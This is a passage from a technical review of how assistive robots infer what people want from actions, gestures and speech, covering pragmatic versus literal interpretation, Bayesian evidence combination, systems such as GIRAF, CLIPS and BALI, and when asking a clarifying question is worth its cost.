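The 60 per cent arises because half of the people who want the L put their block at the side, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape. The table follows Milli and Dragan's ranking, with a tie in the middle. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and so gives them more control over the result. Someone who wanted the L and got the wide shape from the pragmatic robot can put her block on top next time, but nothing a person does will get the wide shape from the literal robot.

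This reply is strongest when people can see how the robot interpreted their last action and try again. It matters less if they can intervene in another way, such as by knocking off the last block or raising a palm.

### What the one-round solution requires

Finding the best strategies for an assistance game is usually too slow for a robot to do on the spot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the players need to keep track only of the current state and the robot's beliefs, but there can be an enormous number of possible beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which one round of reasoning is enough: a person who ignores the robot, a literal robot that watches her, a person who teaches that robot, and a pragmatic robot that expects such a teacher. The resulting strategies are optimal for the whole game if three conditions hold:

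- **Separate signals.** Every goal has at least one best action for the teacher, and none of these actions is also best for another goal.
- **Free signals.** After the teacher's action, the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- **Reliable players.** The proof applies in the limit where both players always choose the best option.

Their algorithm checks the first two conditions and then lists which actions stand for which goal. The grass example meets both, because walking on the grass takes no more effort than walking on the pavement. The earlier rug example fails the second, because each visit to the rug takes effort. Many gestures would fail the first, because a person can point at a mug either to ask for it or to warn about it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the signals that fit several goals.

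The third condition has a large effect. With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape and their standard setting for the robot's own reliability, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape to 95 per cent if the person's β is 10, but only to 53 per cent if β is 3 and 31 per cent if β is 1. The last figure is below the literal robot's maximum.

The person can also have very little reason to choose one signal over the other. If the literal robot she imagines never made mistakes, it would build the L after either move, and a person who wanted an L would have no reason to prefer the top. She prefers it only because she imagines a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them more often when it is less sure. If she imagines a robot with a β of 10, putting her block on top gains her only about 0.0025 points, when each correct block is worth 1. A perfectly rational person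 would act on that difference, but a real one would probably not notice it. She might still choose the same signal because it seems natural.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their theory by calculating both robots' beliefs in the block example over a range of priors and levels of reliability. The results matched the theory, but nobody has yet tested whether people building with such a robot would choose these signals.

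### Working out whether she is teaching

A robot can also treat teaching as another unknown. If t is the probability that the person in the park is teaching, she stays on the pavement with probability (1 − t)/2 when the grass is allowed, and

P(grass is forbidden | pavement) = 2 ÷ (3 − t)

This gives the literal answer when t is 0, the pragmatic answer when t is 1, and 0.8 when t is 1/2. The robot can use ostensive cues to estimate t. Suppose that half of the people are teaching, and that 80 per cent of teachers glance at the robot while 20 per cent of other people do. After a glance, t is 0.8 and the robot is 91 per cent sure that the grass is forbidden. Without a glance, t is 0.2 and it is 71 per cent sure. In the original picnic example, the robot would therefore read the sign only if there had been no glance. Its average payoff would be 0.905, compared with 0.875 for either robot that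 made a fixed assumption.

Milli and Dragan's mixture model brought no such benefit, but their robots saw only moves on a grid, not glances. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also suggest that learners could detect when a person is teaching, though they leave this to future work.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested a similar idea with language. Participants played guides helping tourists pick good mushrooms. They could give an instruction (take the spotted red mushroom) or a description (spots are worth 1 point). Some tourists would visit only the patch the guide could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches. An instruction is most useful for the patch in view, while a description also helps in later patches.

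The pragmatic listener didn't know how many patches the guide had in mind, so it inferred this number, H, along with the value w of each feature of a mushroom:

P(w | message) ∝ Σ P(message | w, H) × P(H) × P(w)

The sum runs over the possible values of H. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of the current patch, so the listener is careful about applying it elsewhere. The researchers tested several listeners on 2,772 messages from 99 people.

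| Listener | Average reward in other patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 |

The listener that inferred the number did slightly better than the one that knew it, presumably because people did not always choose their messages as the theory predicts. But when the listeners went on to learn from picking mushrooms themselves, the one that knew the number did slightly better.

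Even the pragmatic listeners with fixed assumptions beat the literal one, which seems to conflict with the results from the coloured tiles, but the literal listener was a weaker baseline here. It learned nothing general from an instruction and chose at random if the recommended mushroom was missing, whereas a literal robot would have inferred something about the guide's tastes. All the guides were also trying to help, so the experiment tested uncertainty about what they were helping with, not whether they were helping. Its method of inferring intent and reward together should carry over to gestures, but a robot would also need to consider the possibility that a person isn't communicating.

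### Learning a code together

A pragmatic robot and a teacher can also misunderstand each other even when both reason correctly. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. If she expects the robot to bring the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants the red object, and a robot that expects this should bring the red object. This reversed code works as well as the obvious one if they both use it. People tend to settle on the obvious code, but a robot that relies only on the mathematics has no reason to prefer it.

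Players who interact many times can learn a code instead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person's preference can change every round. She sees the preference and acts, the robot sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward. Without assuming anything about whether she is teaching, the robot can keep a separate record for each of her actions and learn which response to it has recently earned good rewards.

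The person's algorithm computes a good joint plan from past preferences and changes plans rarely, so that the robot has time to adapt. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that appear to be hard.

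The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. Halving the average shortfall from the 63 per cent mark takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of plan. The robot also has to see the reward after every round. In a kitchen, it would have to estimate the reward from the woman's reactions, which are unreliable, and she would have to signal as consistently as the algorithm does. The division of labour still seems sensible for household gestures, because a person who keeps to a few consistent signals makes learning much easier for a robot that adapts to her.

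### Facts that should decide the choice

A designer first needs to know whether people are aware that the robot is learning from them. A robot that learns from old security footage should interpret people's actions literally, because nobody in the footage was teaching it. If a robot's owner has just looked at it and slowed down, there is good reason for it to interpret the owner's actions pragmatically for the next few seconds. The designer can estimate what proportion of people are teaching by recording people whose goals are already known, with and without the robot present, and comparing how well a literal robot and a pragmatic robot infer those goals.

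The consequences of the two errors matter as much as the proportion of teachers. If a false conclusion would be serious and checking is easy, the robot should lean towards the literal reading. It can be more pragmatic if people would find constant checking intolerable or can easily undo a mistake.

The designer should also look for goals that people cannot convey to a literal robot. For each goal, the designer can find the actions that someone pursuing only that goal might take, then calculate how confident the robot could become about the goal after seeing them. If the robot could never become confident enough to act on the goal, it needs either a pragmatic interpretation or a separate signal, such as a button or a spoken command. The pragmatic interpretation is most promising when signaling through actions takes the person no extra effort and she can see how the robot understood them.

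A gesture such as pointing has no purely literal reading, but the robot can still choose how much to infer from what the woman did not do. If she points at a clean mug on the far side of the kitchen, a cautious robot brings it and concludes little else. A more pragmatic one also concludes that she rejected the dirty mug beside it. That inference is reasonable only if she could see both mugs.

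## Combining gestures with speech and actions, and deciding when to ask

When the woman points at a mug, she will often say something too, such as "the mug, please", and she may already have filled the kettle. Her words, her gesture and her recent actions are all evidence about what she wants. As with several kinds of feedback, a robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(goal | words, gesture, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(gesture | goal) × P(actions | goal)

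This again assumes that they are independent once the goal is fixed, which is usually false for the parts of a single message.

### One request, counted twice

Suppose she is equally likely to want to make tea or to wash up. Suppose also that people who want tea ask for the mug 80 per cent of the time, and people who want to wash up ask for it 20 per cent of the time. Her request makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of tea. If she also points at the mug, the formula multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the robot becomes 94 per cent sure that she wants tea. But someone who asked for the mug to wash it would be just as likely to point at it, so the probability that she wants tea should stay at 80 per cent. Pointing helps the robot check that she said "mug" and not "jug", but it gives no further evidence about why she wants the mug.

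Filling the kettle was a separate decision. If people who want tea are three times as likely to have done it as people who don't, the odds that the person wants tea rise to 12 to 1, or a probability of 92 per cent, so the robot is right to be more confident.

The double-counting disappears if the robot assumes that her goal leads to a request, and that the request leads to both the words and the gesture:

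P(words, gesture | goal) = Σ P(words | request) × P(gesture | request) × P(request | goal)

The sum is over every request she might have made. If her words and gesture clearly express one request, only the term for that request matters, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many ways she expresses it.

In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) built a robot that searches for objects using vision, words and pointing. They weighted each kind of evidence by raising its likelihood to an adjustable power. Weights below 1 can reduce double-counting. In the example, a weight of one half on both words and gesture gives the correct odds of √4 × √4 = 4 to 1, but the same weights would undervalue two independent signals. With all three kinds of evidence, the robot succeeded in 89 per cent of simulated searches, significantly more than with any one alone.

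People also adjust their words and gestures to suit each other. Someone who says exactly which drawer she means may only wave a finger towards the cabinet. Suppose her words favour the correct drawer over another by 9 to 1, but her finger points 15 degrees away from the correct drawer and 3 degrees away from the other. If the robot assumes a typical pointing error of 6 degrees, it will assign the wrong drawer a probability of 69 per cent. If it assumes that people who speak precisely point loosely, with a typical error of 20 degrees, it will assign the correct drawer a probability of 87 per cent.

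Gestures are most useful when the words are vague. Ghaleb and colleagues found that giving their trained models gestures as well as speech helped most when the models were least certain from speech alone.

### Describing the gesture to a language model

One way to interpret gestures is to put them into words and let a language model reason about them. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models*, built an early system of this kind, called GIRAF. It works roughly like this:

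1. Speech recognition transcribes the instruction and notes when the person said each word.
2. A classifier names the gesture, such as "pointing", from the positions of the joints in the hand.
3. GPT-3.5 (November 2022) receives the instruction and the name of the gesture as two lines of text. It writes a short program that calls functions for finding objects and moving the robot's arm.
4. If the person is pointing at an object, one of these functions keeps only the objects that fit the spoken name, then picks the one closest to a line extended from the index finger.
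5. The robot points its gripper at that object and asks whether it is the right one before picking it up.

Eleven people used GIRAF to have a robot open drawers in a cabinet of 64 and fetch tools, with up to three attempts per item. GIRAF's success rate was more than 70 per cent higher than that of an earlier system that used only words, and people found it easier to communicate what they wanted. Lin and colleagues chose these tasks to show the benefits of pointing, and the earlier system was poor at understanding relative positions. A current model might need less help to find a drawer by row and column, but pointing would still help people who didn't know a tool's name.

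The researchers also wrote 36 scenarios with other gestures, such as a hammering motion with the words "give me the tool that does this". GPT-3.5 produced the right plan in 80.6 per cent of them, but this depended largely on being given a human-written name for each gesture. When it received a description of the hand's shape and movement instead, it succeeded with 75 per cent of pointing and similar gestures, about half of those that depicted something, and none of the conventional signs, such as the thumbs-up.

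Kobzarev, Lykov and Tsetserukou (2025), in *GestLLM*, automated the description. Their program works out which fingers are extended, where they point and which are close together, and puts this into words. A language model then names the gesture, gives its meaning and chooses a task for the robot arm. They had the model name and interpret the gesture first because asking for the task straight away sometimes produced inexplicable answers. GestLLM recognised four unusual gestures, including the Vulcan salute from *Star Trek*, about as well as GPT-4o (May 2024) at close range and much better beyond about two metres. The recognition test did not measure whether GestLLM chose the task the person wanted.

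Both systems can draw on a language model's general knowledge without a list of what every gesture means. But a short description of a gesture leaves out how uncertain the system was about it. If GIRAF's classifier mistakes a point for a fist when someone says "move over here", the language model will send the robot to the person's hand instead of the place she is pointing at. The single line that *GIVE* draws onto the camera image also leaves out this uncertainty.

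### Computing the probability of each goal

Bayesian systems keep track of that uncertainty, but the best-known ones for combining language with actions have not handled gestures. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, used a game in which a human and a robot work together to reach one of four gems in a maze with locked doors. The human gives one instruction at the start, such as asking the robot to unlock the blue door. For each gem, the model computes a joint plan and picks out the actions worth mentioning. GPT-3 then estimates how probable the instruction would be as a way to ask for them:

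P(gem | instruction, moves) ∝ P(gem) × P(instruction | plan) × P(move 1 | plan) × P(move 2 | plan) × …

The language model supplies only one likelihood and does not have to infer the goal. The researchers tested the model on 20 scenes, with and without the instruction.

| Average probability given to the true gem | At the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and moves | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
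| Moves only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helped most at the start, and the moves resolved its remaining ambiguity. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.97 with the judgements of people who watched the same scenes.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) turns the model, which only observed in that experiment, into an assistant called CLIPS. An assistant has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of the human's plan. If it has stood still and assumes the human planned for that, it will conclude that she doesn't need help. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs using only what the human does and says, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals.

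Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 mazes and 25 household tasks. In one household task, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she needs three of each.

| Average probability given to the true goal | Mazes | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
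| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| People | 0.67 | not tested |

GPT-4V (September 2023) scored barely above chance when choosing among four gems, but it has long been superseded and received only the last picture of each scene, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The comparison with versions that used only words or only actions is more useful, because they used the same underlying method as CLIPS. A perfect score was impossible because some scenes fitted more than one goal.

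CLIPS has to consider every goal on a list, but nobody can list everything a person might cook. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model propose likely dishes and revise them as the person cooks. Their system, BALI, also asks questions. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI caused an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps without questions. Asking questions reduced the average to 4.1, and using a larger language model as well reduced it to 3.1. The other methods tested caused between 11 and 13. BALI asked about two questions per session. Each simulated cook followed one of 30 recipes without mistakes, and the only real-world evidence for BALI is three demonstrations in which people announced each action aloud.

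### What it would take to add gestures

The table shows what evidence each system used and whether it could ask for more.

| System | Words | Gestures | Person's task actions | Asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAF, from Lin and colleagues | yes | yes | no | to confirm its choice |
| GestLLM, from Kobzarev and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| LEGS-POMDP, from He and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
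| *MIGU* | yes | yes | no | at most one |
| Maze model, from Ying and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| CLIPS, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| BALI, from Ghose and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |

None of these systems combined all three kinds of evidence. Gestures would fit conveniently into CLIPS, which already models the human as picking a few actions from her plan and putting them into words. Treating a gesture as another expression of the same request would avoid the double-counting.

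To handle pointing, CLIPS would need the probability of the finger's direction given each object she might be asking for. *MIGU* calculates this from the positions of the eye and fingertip, allowing for errors in how people judge direction and distance and in how the camera tracks the hand. It multiplies this probability by a vision-language model's score for how well each object fits the words. Multiplying them assumes that the words and the gesture are independent given the exact spot she means, which avoids the mistake with the tea but not the one with the drawers.

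The choice of line affects accuracy here too. He and colleagues found that a line from eye to wrist missed the target by 24 degrees on average, and one from elbow to wrist by 20 degrees. Averaging several lines reduced the error to 14 degrees. This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence for following the line from the eye, because that line ran through the fingertip, not the wrist.

Mimed gestures have no such geometry, but a language model could estimate how probable a description of the movement would be for each request, as it already does for words. The system would also need the probability of the same movement from someone who isn't signalling. Finally, it would have to stop treating the gesture as a task action. Ying and colleagues noticed that their goal inferences could be distorted when the human stood idle for a few steps, and their model would treat someone who stops to point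 as idle.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the right action gains 1, the wrong one loses 1, and a question costs 0.1. If the robot's confidence in its best guess is p, acting at once is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

on average. If the woman answers truthfully, asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The two are equal when p is 0.95, so the robot should ask below that and act above it. The value of information is how much better the robot expects to do with the answer than without it, here 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p). A question pays when this exceeds its cost.

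The threshold depends on the situation. This table assumes that there are only two possible actions.

| Situation | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 95% |
| The wrong action loses 10, such as spilling hot coffee on her | 99% |
| She gives the wrong answer one time in ten | 85% |
| She can correct a mistake, so that it costs only 0.2 in total | 50%, so never |

The last row probably covers a lot of household work. If the robot brings the wrong mug, she can shake her head and point again, which may be less trouble than answering a question every time.

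A question is also useless if every answer would lead to the same action. In one of CLIPS's mazes, the human asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two red doors. One leads to both of the gems she is likely to want, so CLIPS unlocks it without asking which gem she wants.

Many systems use simpler rules to decide when to ask. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes a robot that asks only when it has failed to identify the object. BALI weighs its uncertainty about the goal against a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. Neither rule considers how bad a mistake would be. *MIGU* compares the value of acting with the value of asking, but it gives a wrong action a value of zero rather than a negative value. It also keeps only the most likely objects, just enough of them to cover at least 90 per cent of the probability. If one object reaches 90 per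 cent by itself, the robot never asks, even if the user has told it to throw that object away.

The robot must also choose a question that she can answer easily. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) proposes balancing how much the robot would learn from a question against how hard it is to answer, for example by asking about a single visible feature such as colour. GIRAF's gripper is another good solution because she only needs to nod.

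### Asking for the sake of a better action

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the value of information to language-model assistants. Its method, REVOIR, has a model propose several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under each meaning and estimates how good the assistant's next action would then be. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort to read the question and reply. If the user can correct mistakes, REVOIR also counts the information in those corrections.

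The test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several remakes. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) and a generous word limit for REVOIR. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions, if the user can't correct answers | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| Same method, but aiming only to reduce uncertainty | 9.1 | 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
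| Asks until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The methods that asked questions had similar scores, so REVOIR's advantage was mostly that it bothered the user less. It was also the only one that needed less from the user when corrections were possible.

The gains were larger in a text simulation of cooking for people with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

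More reasoning did not have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, settings above "low" reasoning effort led to very few questions and no consistent improvement in its answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead listed the answers to several possible meanings at once. It scored higher this way than with any of the methods that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalise long answers. A robot could similarly bring both mugs, but a crowded table might be a nuisance.

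All of this involved text and simulated users. When nine people checked a sample of the conversations on factual questions, they agreed with the simulated user in only 8 of the 18 cases where it was dissatisfied. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulation suggests.

### Three failures and how to test for them

Speech can override a gesture that contradicts it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, someone asks for the leftmost screwdriver and points at it, but GIRAF has mislabeled that screwdriver. GIRAF first discards every object whose label doesn't fit the word "screwdriver", so it picks the middle one, however precisely the person points. In Bayesian terms, the filter gives the right object a likelihood of zero. A tester can check for this problem by varying the words and the gesture one at a time, including some pairs that conflict, such as saying "left"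 while pointing right. The tester needs to know what the person wanted in each case, and should check whether the robot follows the more reliable signal or asks for clarification.

A robot can also be too confident about a vague sign, and then it won't ask when it should. If its confidence is well calibrated, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent sure. Ying and colleagues report the Brier score, as does *MIGU*, which penalises unjustified confidence. The score adds up the squared differences between the robot's probabilities and the truth, counting the right option as 1 and the others as 0, so lower is better. With two mugs, a robot that gives each a 50 per cent chance scores 0.5, while one that is 95 per cent sure of the wrong mug scores 1.8.

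Calibration tests should include movements that were not signals. In the GIRAF study, people pressed a foot pedal before each instruction, so the robot did not have to detect when one was coming. *MIGU*'s 100 test scenes all contained an instruction and a target. Suppose a woman makes 1,000 hand movements in a day, of which 10 are signals to the robot. If the robot detects 9 of the signals and mistakes 2 per cent of the other movements for signals, it will respond to about 29 movements, and only 31 per cent of them will be real signals. A robot that assigned 90 per cent confidence to each one would be badly calibrated, but a test containing only real signals would not reveal this.

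A test that measures only success makes it hard to detect when a robot asks too many questions, because a robot that asks about everything may do very well. A fairer test deducts points for each question and compares the robot with one that always asks and one that never does. It should include tasks in which every answer leads to the same action, so that any question is a mistake. It should also include people who sometimes reply "whatever you think is right". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR still did well when simulated users dismissed a fifth of its questions. The test should also cover an ordinary day, not just a series of requests. If the robot in the last example asked about every apparent signal, about 20 of its 29 questions would be about movements that meant nothing.
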